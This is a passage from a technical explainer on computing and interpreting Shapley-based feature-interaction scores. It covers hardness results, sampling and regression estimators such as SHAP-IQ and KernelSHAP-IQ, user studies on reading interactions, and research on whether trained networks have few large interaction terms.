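The analyst can avoid this by choosing k = 3 and reporting only the single and pair scores. For 100 features, these scores take 5,051 evaluations, but they no longer sum to the prediction because the triples are missing, and they come entirely from nearly empty inputs. With the same number of evaluations, the analyst can instead start from the full input and mask at most two features at a time, which gives the joint effects that Singhvi and colleagues measured. These effects describe the model on inputs much closer to the real one, though they are not dividends.

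### Why an exact method cannot skip a coalition

Suppose an algorithm is meant to calculate every dividend of any game exactly without evaluating v(U) for one coalition, U. Take two games that agree everywhere except on U, where the second game's output is higher by c. The algorithm receives the same outputs for both games, so it returns the same answer. But the alternating sum for a(N) includes v(U) with a plus or minus sign, so the two games' values of a(N) differ by c. The answer is therefore wrong for at least one game, and the error has no limit because c can be arbitrarily large.

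In the three-feature majority game, if nobody has evaluated {A, B} and its value is really 5 instead of 1, the triple's dividend is −6 instead of −2. Nobody can detect this from the other seven outputs, because they are the same whether the value is 1 or 5. Choosing each coalition based on earlier outputs doesn't help, since the choices would also be the same in either case.

The argument also applies to exact Shapley values and top-order Shapley-Taylor scores, since v(U) has a non-zero weight in those too. But the weights are much smaller than in a(N), where every coalition has a weight of 1 or −1. With 100 features and k = 2, a coalition containing 49 of the features outside a pair has a weight of about 4 × 10^−31 in that pair's score, so leaving out its output would noticeably change the score only if that output were extremely large. This is why sampling can estimate low-order scores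 from a small fraction of the coalitions.

The argument assumes that the game can be anything and that the analyst sees only outputs. If the analyst knows in advance that a model with 100 features has no dividends above order 2, then 5,051 evaluations determine all 2^100 outputs. The analyst can also avoid the bound by using the model's internal structure.

### Exact scores for particular kinds of model

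The problem is hard in general, even with access to the model's internals. Kolpaczki cites a 1994 proof by Deng and Papadimitriou that computing the Shapley value is NP-hard, and adds that the result extends to the Shapley interaction index. Nobody knows an algorithm that solves an NP-hard problem in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the input size, and most computer scientists believe there is none. Research has therefore concentrated on which kinds of model are exceptions.

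Decision trees are the best-known exception. TreeSHAP, described in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018), computes exact Shapley values for tree-based models in polynomial time. If an ensemble sums the outputs of its trees, TreeSHAP can score each tree separately and add the scores, because Shapley values are linear.

This shortcut fails if the ensemble outputs a class, such as the winner of a vote among the trees. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) proves that exact Shapley values for these ensembles are hard to compute as the number of trees m grows. Its algorithm takes time proportional to the input size raised to the power m. For example, if an algorithm checks every combination of one path per tree and each tree has 100 paths, two trees give 10,000 combinations and ten trees give 10^20. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) distinguishes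 this growth from a milder kind, in which the power of the input size stays fixed and m affects only a multiplying factor. The hardness proof is strong evidence that no algorithm for voting ensembles can achieve the milder growth. An analyst with a large forest can avoid the problem by explaining the trees' average score instead of the winning class, although that answers a slightly different question.

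The masking convention can also determine whether the calculation is feasible. For conditional masking, one of the simplest descriptions of dependent features is a Naive Bayes network, in which a single variable influences all the features and they are otherwise independent. *Beyond Shapley* (2026) reports that even with this description, exact Shapley values are #P-hard to compute for trivial models. The paper studies asymmetric Shapley values, which average only over the orders in which causes enter before their effects. If the network is also the causal graph, asymmetric values can be computed in polynomial time for exactly those models whose ordinary Shapley values can be computed in polynomial time when the features are independent. These models include decision trees. However, asymmetric values are different scores, so using them to speed up the calculation changes what the explanation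 measures.

Heidari, Li and Rabusseau (2026), in *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks*, replace the model with a tensor network trained to imitate it. Like the multilinear extension, the network takes a probability t for every feature and returns the average output over all coalitions, so one run replaces exponentially many.

In the majority game, feature A changes the output when exactly one of B and C is present. If each is present independently with probability t, A's average contribution is 2t(1 − t). Three values determine this quadratic, such as those at t = 0, 1/2 and 1, which are 0, 1/2 and 0. Its average over t from 0 to 1 is 1/3, which is A's Shapley value. With n features, scoring one feature takes 2n runs of the surrogate and scoring one pair takes 4(n − 1), which is 396 for 100 features. The same runs also give the pair's Shapley-Taylor score at k =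 2, because only the weighting over t changes.

On standard tabular datasets, the method was 25 to 1,000 times faster than a leading sampling method at similar accuracy. Its scores are exact for the surrogate, but their accuracy for the original model depends on how well the surrogate imitates it. Heidari and colleagues prove that if the surrogate is off by at most ε on every coalition, a Shapley value is off by at most 2ε and a pair score by at most 4ε. But nobody can check all 2^100 coalitions of 100 features. An analyst can measure the error on a sample of them, and small errors there make a small ε plausible but don't prove it.

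### What a longer list reveals

An analyst who can compute the scores still has to decide how many to show. The index at order k has n scores for k = 1, n(n + 1)/2 for k = 2 and n(n² + 5)/6 for k = 3 (Pelegrina, Kolpaczki and Hüllermeier, 2026, *Shapley Value Approximation Based on k-Additive Games*). For 20 features, the index has 20, 210 and 1,350 scores at these orders, while the complete list has 1,048,575.

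The usual argument for a larger k is that it reduces the mixing of higher-order effects into the scores. This is true of effects involving at most k features. Larger effects can become harder to see. Suppose a model outputs 9 when all of ten features are present and 0 otherwise. The Shapley-Taylor index divides the 9 as follows:

| k | Subsets sharing the effect | Score of each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.9 |
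| 2 | 45 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 120 | 0.075 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.036 |
| 9 | 10 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 1 | 9 |

Raising k from 1 to 5 makes the list longer and each score smaller, so an analyst who ignores small scores would miss the ten-way effect altogether. That effect appears as a single entry only at k = 10. Raising k from 2 to 3 is therefore worthwhile if the analyst expects three-way effects, but it is a poor way to look for effects that involve many more features.

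The complete list of dividends avoids mixing the effects of different subsets, but it only restates the model's 2^n outputs in another form and is no shorter. It helps a reader only if most of the dividends are negligible, which has to be checked on trained models because it can't be determined by counting subsets.

In *Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations*, Xu, Cüppers and Vreeken (2024) scored every subset of ten features for one prediction of bicycle rentals, and 751 of the 1,024 scores were non-zero. Temperature took part in positive and negative high-order interactions of about equal strength, so the researchers could not tell which of these interactions mattered.

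The second example is a hospital patient with Covid-19 whose survival a random forest had predicted correctly. The n-Shapley explanation had 2,516 scores and took 30 minutes to compute, compared with one second for ordinary Shapley values. Age and hypertension together raised the predicted chance of survival by 7.8 points, while the combination of those two with diabetes and race lowered it by 9 points. Both scores may be correct, but a doctor can't use either without adding up the scores of the other subsets of the same four features.

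### How many interactions people can follow

In *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), Graeme Halford and his colleagues tested how large an interaction people can understand. The participants, 30 academics according to UQ News (2005), saw bar graphs of interactions between variables and completed written descriptions to match. Accuracy and speed fell significantly from three-way to four-way interactions. A typical comment about the four-way problems was "Everything fell apart and I had to go back". On five-way interactions, the participants did no better than chance.

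The experiment did not involve model explanations, but interpreting a four-feature dividend is similarly demanding. The dividend is the change in a three-way effect when a fourth feature is added, and the three-way effect is the change in a pair's effect when a third is added. This is a good reason to stop at triples by default. A familiar phrase may be an exception, since a reader can treat "take it easy" as one unit without working through its parts.

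Even pairs can be hard to understand, depending on the readers and the display. In *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020) tested doctors on charts from models with single and pair terms. The doctors judged whether statements about the charts were true, and 83% of their 360 answers were correct, where guessing would give about half. They felt confident in their answers. Their understanding depended on how complicated the charted functions were.

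Less specialised readers did worse in *EUCA* (2021), a study of explanations for end users. Only a few participants correctly read a heatmap of two interacting features. Some wanted to pick pairs themselves, and one thought the system shouldn't show a pair such as age and body weight unless the interaction was significant. Experts can struggle too. *FINCH* (2025) presents a tool that shows how a prediction changes as the user adds features to a subset. Five machine-learning experts tried it and gave it a usability score of 82 out of 100. But all five struggled with the view that separated the interaction effect from the single effects, and only three eventually felt they understood it. Five people are too few to estimate how common the problem is.

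*Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (2018) found that explanations with interactions tended to reproduce a model's outputs best, but machine-learning practitioners in its user study made better use of purely additive ones. Both kinds of explanation described whole models, so the result may not apply to explanations of a single prediction with one or two interactions.

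None of these studies gave people a long list of subset scores and measured what they could do with it. Researchers who show people interaction scores for text usually keep the list very short. *Can I trust you more?* (2018) recruited 60 online workers to compare explanations of a sentiment model, each with at most one interaction. The first interaction may well be the most valuable. In separate measurements on the same model, an approximation built from single words had a mean squared error of 0.101. Adding one interaction reduced the error to 0.056, and adding all the detected interactions reduced it to 0.024.

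*One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020) used a test that would also suit longer lists. Participants saw two partly covered versions of an image and chose the one that the classifier was more likely to give the same label as the original, once without an explanation and once with one. Repeating the task with lists of 10, 50 and 200 subset scores would show at what point additional scores stop helping people predict the model.

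### Grouping features into phrases or regions

An analyst can reduce both the computation and the reading by treating several features as one. If a 100-word review is divided into ten phrases, there are 1,024 coalitions of phrases, which take ten seconds to evaluate. Evaluating them all gives exact Shapley-Taylor scores, and at k = 2 there are 55 to read. For images, the usual groups are superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. *Can I trust you more?* used superpixels to reduce photographs to about 30 features each. An analyst can manage 30 single-feature scores, but 30 features still form over a billion coalitions.

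After grouping, the dividend of a set of groups is the sum of the original dividends of every subset that has at least one feature from each of those groups and none from any other group. If "not good" is one group, its dividend is −1 + 3 − 4 = −2. If "take it easy" is one group, a single score replaces the seven dividends of its words, pairs and triple. The total stays the same, and for a fixed phrase the reader probably wants the single score.

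A single score for a group of words hides the group's internal structure. A score of −2 for "not good" could also come from a model that scores the words separately and ignores negation. Opposite effects can also cancel, so a group with one word that adds 2 and another that subtracts 2 scores 0 and looks irrelevant. Very long phrases are also hard to use, which is why *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection* (2020) limited phrases to five words when nine annotators had to guess a model's predictions from them.

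Groups drawn from grammar or image boundaries may not match what the model combines. Xu and colleagues therefore choose the groups from the model's behaviour. Every feature belongs to exactly one group G, v(∅) is set to 0, and the best grouping minimises

[v(N) − Σ_G v(G)]² + λ Σ_G |G|(|G| − 1)/2

The first term is small when the groups' separate outputs add up to the prediction. The second counts the pairs of features inside groups, and λ sets the penalty for each pair. Without that penalty, a single group containing every feature would always score best. Ten features can be grouped in 115,975 ways, so the method first tests whether each pair has a joint effect that differs from zero on average across contexts. It then considers only groups whose features are connected by chains of such pairs. The exact search handles up to 32 features within an hour, and a faster approximate search handles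 hundreds.

For the Covid patient, this method reduced the explanation to six groups. One group combined age, hypertension and diabetes. The patient was 55, younger than most in the data, which weakened the effect of the two conditions. On a credit dataset, the grouped scores explained about 90% of the variation in the model's outputs for new inputs, compared with 60–70% for Shapley and n-Shapley values. In a user study by Xu and colleagues, people rated the grouped explanations as more interpretable and trustworthy, but such ratings do not measure whether people understood the model better.

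The method can still miss interactions, because its first term measures fit only on the full input. Suppose one pair of features adds 4 to the prediction, another pair subtracts 4, and no feature has an effect alone. Leaving all four features ungrouped then fits the prediction exactly and incurs no penalty, so the explanation shows neither pair. In the majority game, the pair test misses the interactions because each pair's joint effects of 1 and −1 average to 0, so the features stay separate.

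Allowing each feature in only one group also causes a problem when interactions overlap. In "not good or funny", the word "not" reverses both "good" and "funny". The method must either group all three words, which hides the two separate reversals, or leave out one of the reversals. Xu and colleagues plan to let a feature belong to several groups, which would show both reversals but make the list longer.

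## Estimating low-order scores by sampling subsets

Grouping does not help an analyst who wants a score for every original word and every pair of words. Suppose the text is a 20-word review, k is 2, and the analyst can run the model on 2,000 of the 1,048,576 coalitions. With the Shapley-Taylor index, scores below order k are plain dividends, so the analyst can compute the 20 single-word scores exactly from 21 of those evaluations. Each of the 190 pair scores is an average over contexts, which the analyst has to estimate from a sample.

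### Sampling random orders

The simplest method follows the index's definition but uses a random sample of feature orders instead of all of them. In each sampled order, Tsai and colleagues compute the joint effect of every subset of size k, given the features that come before all its members. They then average each subset's joint effects over the sampled orders.

In the three-feature majority game, the order A, B, C gives joint effects of 1 for {A, B} and {A, C}, since nothing comes before A, and −1 for {B, C}, since A is already present. The order B, C, A gives 1 for {A, B} and {B, C} and −1 for {A, C}. After these two orders, the estimates are 1 for {A, B} and 0 for the other two pairs, while the exact scores are all 1/3.

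The estimates are unbiased, meaning their average over all possible samples is the exact score. They also satisfy efficiency for each order separately.

Sampling orders takes many evaluations. At k = 2, each order needs the output on every coalition made up of the first few features and at most one later feature. There are n(n + 1)/2 + 1 of these coalitions, or 211 for 20 features. Later orders can reuse a few outputs, but 2,000 evaluations are still enough for only about ten orders. In the majority game, ten random orders give a pair a negative score in about one run in 13, although its exact score is positive.

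Sampling orders works best when a subset's joint effect hardly changes with the context. If all subsets of more than k features have zero dividends, the joint effect is the same in every context and a single order gives the exact scores. The method suits the Shapley interaction index less well, because an order contributes to a pair's score only if the two features are next to each other. With 20 features, each order updates only 19 of the 190 pairs.

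### Reusing each coalition for every score

A single model output can contribute to all the pair scores at once. Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues (2023), in *SHAP-IQ*, rewrite an interaction score as a weighted sum of outputs instead of joint effects:

I(S) = Σ_U w_S(U) · [v(U) − v(∅)]

The sum runs over all coalitions U, including those that overlap with S. For Shapley-Taylor scores of order k, with r standing for the number of members of S in U, the weight is

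w_S(U) = (−1)^{k−r} · (k/n) / C(n−1, |U|−r)

In the majority game, evaluating coalition {A, B} once updates the estimated scores of all three pairs, because its output has a weight of 2/3 in the score of {A, B} and −1/3 in the scores of {A, C} and {B, C}.

SHAP-IQ draws coalitions at random with known probabilities p(U). For every S, it multiplies each output by w_S(U)/p(U) and averages the results. Dividing by p(U) compensates for some coalitions being drawn less often than others. The smallest and largest coalitions are few and have large weights, so SHAP-IQ evaluates them all and samples only the sizes in between. It works inwards from the empty and full inputs, and evaluates every coalition of a given size if the budget would otherwise draw each one at least once on average.

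The estimates are unbiased. For the Shapley-Taylor index and n-Shapley values, they also satisfy efficiency, because the weights of a sampled coalition sum to zero across the subsets of size k. In the majority game, the weights of {A, B} sum to 2/3 − 1/3 − 1/3 = 0, so sampling error can shift value between pairs but can't change their total. The weights do not sum to zero for Faith-Shap, which fits the model's outputs by weighted regression.

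Fumagalli and colleagues also bound the error. With m sampled coalitions, the probability that a score is off by more than ε is at most σ²/(mε²), where σ² is the variance of one coalition's contribution. The analyst can estimate σ² from the sample. If σ² is 4, then with 2,000 coalitions the chance of an error above 0.1 is at most 20%. This bound is conservative, since the chance is only about 2.5% if the errors are roughly normally distributed.

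On 14-word film reviews with k = 3, SHAP-IQ estimated the Shapley-Taylor and Shapley interaction scores much more accurately than sampling random orders did. The exhaustive part of SHAP-IQ was also surprisingly accurate without any sampling. It is biased because it leaves out medium-sized coalitions, but it adds no random noise.

SHAP-IQ is less accurate than sampling random orders on models with weak interactions. If a model adds 1 for each feature, every joint effect is 0, and a single random order gives exactly that result. SHAP-IQ adds up large positive and negative terms that cancel only on average, so its estimates include small interactions that do not exist.

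Stratified sampling reduces this noise by grouping similar coalitions. For each subset S, *SVARM-IQ* (2024) sorts the coalitions into strata according to which members of S they contain and how many other features they contain. It averages the outputs within each stratum, then combines the averages with fixed weights to estimate the score of S. A pair among 20 features has 4 × 19 = 76 strata. Every sampled coalition falls into one stratum for each pair, so each evaluation again updates all the scores.

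Because the strata do not depend on the index, the same sample can estimate several indices without further evaluations, which makes it easy to check whether a conclusion depends on the choice of index. However, the algorithm starts every average at 0, so a stratum that receives no coalitions can bias the score. Efficiency can also fail, because the strata of different pairs receive different numbers of coalitions and the errors no longer cancel.

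### Fitting the scores by regression

Faith-Shap scores are the coefficients of a regression, so they can be estimated from a sample of coalitions instead of the full table of outputs. Tsai and colleagues draw coalitions with probabilities proportional to the regression weights. They then fit the scores to the sampled outputs by least squares, requiring an exact match on the empty and full inputs so that the scores still satisfy efficiency.

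The regression estimate can be biased because computing it involves inverting a matrix that depends on the sample. Its average over many samples may therefore differ from the exact score, although the difference shrinks as the sample grows. The regression also estimates all the scores together, whereas SHAP-IQ can estimate only the few that the analyst wants.

With 20 features and k = 2, there are 210 unknown scores, and 2,000 evaluations give about ten equations per unknown. If the model has no dividends above order 2, the fit is exact once the sampled coalitions determine all the unknowns. Any higher-order dividends act like noise in the regression.

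*KernelSHAP-IQ* (Fumagalli, Muschalik et al., 2024) extends regression to the Shapley interaction index. It samples coalitions once, then solves one regression for each order. The first regression estimates the single-feature Shapley values. The second fits the pair scores to what the first left unexplained, and so on up to order k.

In the "not good" example, the Shapley values of −3 and 1 predict −3 for "not" alone and 1 for "good" alone. The model outputs −1 and 3, so both predictions are too low by 2. The second regression adds minus half of a pair's score to the prediction for every coalition that contains exactly one of the two features. A pair score of −4 therefore adds 2 to both predictions and removes the errors.

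Fumagalli and colleagues prove that, for inputs with at least four features, the pair estimates converge to the exact scores as the sample grows. For larger subsets, their convergence result relies on a conjecture that they checked numerically. They do not claim that the estimates are unbiased, and they warn that errors at low orders carry over to higher ones. A very large weight on the full input makes the single-feature scores sum to the prediction almost exactly. Converting the results to n-Shapley values preserves that sum, even if the pair scores are inaccurate.

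KernelSHAP-IQ was more accurate than sampling random feature orderings, SHAP-IQ and SVARM-IQ on models of bicycle rentals and Californian house prices. On 14-word reviews, it was about as good as SVARM-IQ for pairs and better for triples. A simpler variant that fits scores of all orders in one regression gave good estimates from small samples, but its pair scores do not converge to the exact values.

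Pelegrina and colleagues include pair and triple terms in a regression to improve the estimates of single-feature Shapley values. They prove that, for k up to 3, fitting this regression to all coalitions gives the exact Shapley values, even when the model has larger interactions.

Regression can exceed the available memory before it uses up the budget of model evaluations. Scoring every subset of one to three features among 100 involves 166,750 unknowns. A standard least-squares solution uses a square table with that many rows, which takes about 220 gigabytes at double precision.

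### Faith-Shap's apparent advantage

Tsai and colleagues measured how many evaluations each index needed before the average squared error of its pair scores fell below 10⁻³. They tested BERT on classifying 15-word film reviews and a tree-based model on 17 columns of data from a bank's marketing campaign. They computed the exact scores from all coalitions and averaged the results over 50 inputs and 20 random repetitions.

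| Index and method | Reviews | Bank records |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Taylor, random orders | 2,781 | 7,368 |
| Shapley interaction, random orders | 3,960 | 10,422 |
| Faith-Shap, regression | 887 | 894 |

Faith-Shap needed about a third as many evaluations as Shapley-Taylor on the reviews and an eighth as many on the bank records. But the estimation methods also differed, since Faith-Shap was estimated by regression and Shapley-Taylor from random orders. For 15 features, one random order uses 121 evaluations, so 2,781 evaluations cover only about 25 orders. The regression, unlike the random-order method, also had a penalty that pushes small scores towards 0, which helps when most pairs hardly interact.

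The SHAP-IQ experiments suggest that much of the gap comes from the estimation method. Replacing random orders with SHAP-IQ greatly improved the Shapley-Taylor estimates without changing the index. For Faith-Shap, regression was better than SHAP-IQ on the reviews but worse on an artificial game with 30 features. That game was a sum of 50 unanimity games on sets of random size, so most of its effects involved many features. This probably made it hard for a regression on pairs. Tsai and colleagues found regression more efficient than random orders in artificial games with 70 and 90 features, where effects involved at most five and ten features.

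The error threshold is also fairly loose for small scores. An average squared error of 10⁻³ means a typical error of about 0.03 per pair, which is accurate enough for the score of 0.818 that Faith-Shap gave "Never" and "forgot", but not for ranking pairs whose scores are around 0.02.

### Why larger subsets need more samples

Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, analyse a basic form of SHAP-IQ that samples all its coalitions. It picks a size from 0 to n with equal probability and then a random coalition of that size. For the Shapley interaction index, the variance of a score for k features is at most

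c · M² · log n / m for k = 1

c · M² · n^{k−1} / m for k ≥ 2

Here M is the largest absolute output, m is the number of samples, and c depends only on k. For a fixed m, doubling the number of features can double the variance of a pair score and quadruple the variance of a triple score.

Their exact variance formula gives concrete numbers. Suppose all outputs lie between −1 and 1, and the analyst wants a standard error of 0.1, meaning that estimates typically miss the exact score by about that much. In the worst case, the method needs this many samples:

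| Size of subset | 20 features | 100 features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 760 | 1,050 |
| 2 | 5,800 | 22,000 |
| 3 | 40,000 | 580,000 |

Most of the error comes from a few coalitions that have large weights but rarely appear in the sample. For a pair among 20 features, one of these is the coalition that contains exactly that pair. The method picks size 2 with probability 1/21 and then this pair with probability 1/190, so the coalition appears on average once in 3,990 draws. Its weight in the score is 1/19, so the method multiplies the coalition's output by 3,990/19 = 210 to compensate for its rarity. Most samples miss the coalition, and those that include it give it too much weight. The multiplier is 21 for a single feature and 1,330 for a triple.

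This is why the full SHAP-IQ method evaluates every one of the smallest and largest coalitions. With 20 features, 422 coalitions have at most two features present or at most two masked. After evaluating these, the analyst needs about 2,000 samples instead of 5,800 to estimate a pair score with the same worst-case accuracy.

The formula also applies to Shapley-Taylor pair scores, which need more samples because they give more weight to nearly empty contexts. These scores need about 9,100 samples without the exhaustive step and 2,700 with it. The analyst with 2,000 evaluations would have 1,578 left for sampling after the exhaustive step, which gives a worst-case standard error of 0.13. With that error, the analyst could detect a strong negation but not a subtle change of emphasis.

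Estimates for real models are usually less noisy than in the worst case, which requires outputs near 1 or −1 on almost every coalition. The analyst can also reduce the noise by subtracting a simpler game whose scores are known and sampling only the remainder. For example, subtracting the single-feature dividends leaves the Shapley-Taylor pair scores unchanged. Thies and colleagues' ProxySHAP method subtracts a fitted surrogate model instead.

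### Choosing a budget

Sampling is unnecessary when there is time to evaluate every coalition. Fourteen features have 16,384 coalitions, which take under three minutes at a hundredth of a second each. For longer inputs, a short pilot run gives a better estimate of how many samples are needed than the worst-case bound does. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples, so if 1,000 samples give an error of 0.08, reaching 0.02 takes about 16,000.

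The error must be small compared with the scores the analyst wants to report, and smaller still if the analyst is looking for the largest scores. Suppose none of the 190 pairs interact and each estimate has a standard error of 0.1. About nine pairs will still score above 0.2 or below −0.2 by chance, and every score in a list of the top ten pairs would be noise.

As a rule of thumb, Thies and colleagues recommend correcting a surrogate's scores by sampling when the input has fewer than 30 features, or when the number of samples is far larger than n^{k−1}. For medium-sized inputs in their experiments, this meant more than 10,000 evaluations. With fewer evaluations, the correction often made the scores of larger subsets worse. An analyst who can't draw enough samples for triples is better off reporting only pairs.

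Repeating the estimate with fresh random coalitions shows whether enough coalitions were sampled. If the ten largest pairs change substantially between runs, the ranking is not reliable. If a pair's score changes sign, the analyst can't say whether its joint effect is positive or negative. Averaging the runs gives a more accurate estimate than any one of them.

Another warning sign is that the estimated scores don't add up to v(N) − v(∅). With stratified sampling, this can mean that too few coalitions were sampled from some strata. Random orders, SHAP-IQ for Shapley-Taylor scores, and Faith-Shap's constrained regression give the correct total even when the individual scores are poor, so a wrong total from these methods points to a programming error rather than a small sample.

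The open-source package shapiq includes most of these methods. Thies and colleagues used its versions of random-order sampling, SHAP-IQ, SVARM-IQ and KernelSHAP-IQ in their 2026 comparison. The random-order version they used covers only the Shapley interaction index, so Shapley-Taylor scores require another estimator. The abbreviation STII refers to the Shapley-Taylor index, SII to the Shapley interaction index, k-SII to the n-Shapley values and FSII to Faith-Shap.

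## Whether trained networks have only a few large dividends

Sampling can estimate the scores of single features and pairs, but it does not identify which of the 2^n dividends are large. If only a few are large, a short list of them could approximate a model's output on every masked input. Quanshi Zhang's research group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University has argued since 2021 that trained neural networks normally have only a few large dividends. The group also makes the stronger claim that these dividends are the patterns, or "concepts", that a network uses to reach its output.

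### The first experiments

Ren, Li and colleagues trained networks to classify short texts, handwritten digits, faces and rows of tables. They computed every dividend for an input and found that 10 to 100 of them were usually enough to approximate the output. Li and Zhang extended the experiments to three-dimensional point clouds and more network designs. They counted a dividend as large if its absolute value exceeded 5% of the largest one, and found about 20 to 80 large dividends per input.

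These counts depend on the masking as well as the network. Ren, Li and colleagues acknowledge this, and they adjust the baseline values to shorten the list, moving each by at most a tenth of a standard deviation from the column's average. Larger moves can change the count greatly. Suppose a model multiplies ten inputs that all equal 1. With a baseline of 0, the output is 0 unless every feature is present, so there is one non-zero dividend. With a baseline of ½, each feature that is present doubles the output, and all 1,023 non-empty subsets have the same dividend, 1/1,024.

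The researchers also measured how much of the output a short list of dividends explains. They added up the absolute values of the listed dividends, then divided this total by the sum of the total and the absolute value of the remainder. The remainder is the output for the full input minus the sum of the listed dividends, so omitted dividends with opposite signs can cancel. If the list omits only two dividends, 5 and −5, the remainder is 0 and the list appears complete, but it gives the wrong output for a masked input that contains only one of the two sets of features.

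### Three assumptions about masked inputs

In a proof presented in 2024, Ren, Gao and colleagues give conditions under which few dividends can be large. Let ū(m) be the average of v(S) − v(∅) over all coalitions of m features. The assumptions are:

- No high orders: every set of more than M features has a dividend of 0, where M is smaller than n.
- Rising output: ū(m) never falls as m increases. The researchers use the log-odds of the correct class or predicted word as the output, so this means that the network is on average more confident when it sees more of the input.
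- Limited loss of confidence: for any m′ below m, ū(m′) is at least (m′/m)^p · ū(m), where p is a positive constant. With p = 1, halving the number of features present costs at most half of the average output, and with p = 2 it costs at most three quarters.

Small games can violate these assumptions. For "not good", the average output falls from 1 with one word present to −2 with both. If the output measures negative sentiment instead, the average still falls from 0 with no words to −1 with one, then rises to 2 with both. In the three-feature majority game, the output is 0 with one feature present and 1 with two, so no value of p satisfies the last assumption.

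The proof first connects these averages to the dividends. Write A(k) for the sum of all dividends of sets with k features. A random coalition of m features contains any particular set of k features with probability C(m, k)/C(n, k), so

ū(m) = Σ_k [C(m, k)/C(n, k)] · A(k)

When we compare m features with a single one, the last assumption gives ū(m) ≤ m^p · ū(1). Every average therefore lies between 0 and n^p · ū(1). Since the averages are weighted sums of the totals A(k), this limits the totals too. Ren, Gao and colleagues show that each A(k) grows roughly as n^(p+δ), where δ is a correction to the exponent.

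The last step goes from the total to the number of large dividends. Let R(k) be the number of dividends of size k whose absolute value is at least a threshold τ, and let η(k) be the fraction of their total absolute size that survives when positive and negative dividends are added together:

η(k) = A(k) / Σ_{|S|=k} |a(S)|

The large dividends alone contribute at least τ · R(k) to the sum in the denominator, so

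R(k) ≤ |A(k)| / (τ · |η(k)|)

If η(k) is not small, the number of large dividends of each size grows about as slowly as A(k). For 100 features and p = 1.5, n^p is 1,000, but there are 161,700 triples and 3.9 million sets of four.

### Where cancellation enters

The second and third assumptions concern only average outputs, which depend on the dividends only through the totals A(k). In any game with ten features that satisfies all three assumptions with M at least 2, adding a large number c to the dividends of 22 of the 45 pairs and subtracting c from 22 others changes no total. Every average therefore stays the same and the assumptions still hold, but 44 pairs now have large dividends.

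The assumptions therefore guarantee a short list only if positive and negative dividends for subsets of the same size do not nearly cancel. Ren, Gao and colleagues treat near-cancellation as a separate case, in which the bound is much higher but still far below the number of subsets unless η(k) is exponentially small.

The theorem's limit on δ also depends on a weighted sum of coefficients from the totals for different subset sizes k. If the terms of this sum nearly cancel, δ can be large, and n^(p+δ) is no longer a useful limit.

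The bound is also hard to use on a particular input. Substituting the definition of η(k) turns the right-hand side into the sum of the dividends' absolute values divided by τ. This bound holds for any list of numbers. For example, if the absolute values sum to 100, at most 20 of them can be 5 or more. Calculating the bound this way requires all the dividends, and an analyst who has them can count the large ones directly.

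### A thousand sentences, ten words each

Ren, Gao and colleagues tested the theory on three language models from 2022 and 2023, which are small by current standards. They gave the models the openings of 1,000 paragraphs from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, and had them predict the next word. In each opening, they chose ten words as features, which gave 1,024 coalitions, and left the rest unmasked. The threshold was again 5% of the largest dividend.

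| | OPT-1.3B | LLaMA-7B | Aquila-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts with rising average output | 89.9% | 84.5% | 87.5% |
| Large dividends in these texts | 29 | 51 | 30 |
| Large dividends in the other texts | 43 | 80 | 66 |
| Upper bound from the theorem | 198 | 293 | 184 |

The last three rows are averages. The estimated p was between about 0.9 and 1.5. The texts that violated the assumption of rising output had more large dividends, but still far fewer than 1,024, so something other than this assumption must keep the number small.

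The number of large dividends also varied widely between texts. For OPT-1.3B, the mean was 29 and the standard deviation was 52, so at least one text must have had more than 120.

The experiment hardly tests the assumption that there are no high-order dividends. The researchers used ten words as features and set M to 9, which excludes only the dividend of all ten words together. They also plotted the dividends by set size and found that those for large sets were usually close to zero. However, they made this plot after adding OR terms and removing what they took to be noise.

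They also removed noise before counting the large dividends. An optimiser adjusted the output for each masked input by up to 4% of v(N) − v(∅) to minimise the total absolute size of the interactions. A five-word dividend combines 32 outputs, so these adjustments can change it by up to 1.28 times the whole effect of the ten words. Some correction is reasonable, because the noise in a dividend grows with the size of the set. But the counts come from outputs adjusted to give few large dividends, and they would be more convincing alongside counts from the original outputs.

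### Parity, periodic functions and other exceptions

Ren, Gao and colleagues list several cases in which a model has many large dividends. One is random noise in the outputs. Another is an OR of many features, as in their example of a network that recognises sky if any one of many patches is blue. A third is a periodic function, such as the sine of the sum of the features.

Parity is the most extreme case. Suppose the output is 1 when an odd number of features is present and −1 otherwise. The dividend of a set of s features then has absolute value 2^s. With ten features, the largest absolute value is 1,024, so the 5% threshold is about 51, and 386 subsets have dividends that exceed it in absolute value. Each of the 252 sets of five features has a dividend of absolute value 32, which counts as small even though the output is always 1 or −1.

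The researchers trained a network to judge whether a sequence of ten binary digits contained an odd number of ones. Its p was between 9.9 and 19.7, far above the values for the language models. They argue that ordinary classification is different because a useful network must handle partly hidden objects and missing words. They say they aim to identify conditions that lead to few large dividends, and they do not claim that every network meets those conditions.

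This argument is plausible for photographs, where objects often hide one another. It is weaker for text with arbitrary words masked, which may be unlike anything in a model's training data. It also supports only the assumptions about average confidence and does not rule out cancellation.

### Adding OR terms

To handle OR rules, the group supplements the AND interactions that dividends measure with OR interactions, which contribute when at least one member of a set is present. In a review that calls a film "boring and disappointing", either adjective may be enough to make the prediction negative, so a single OR interaction can replace three dividends.

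Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs*, describe how to find both kinds. The method splits each output into two parts:

v_and(S) = ½v(S) + γ(S)

v_or(S) = ½v(S) − γ(S)

The AND interactions are the dividends of v_and. The OR interactions come from the same calculation on v_or with "present" and "absent" exchanged, and with the opposite sign:

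a_or(S) = −Σ_{T ⊆ S} (−1)^{|S|−|T|} v_or(N∖T)

The number γ(S) can take any value for each coalition S, and an optimiser sets these values to minimise the total absolute size of all AND and OR interactions. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) still uses this procedure.

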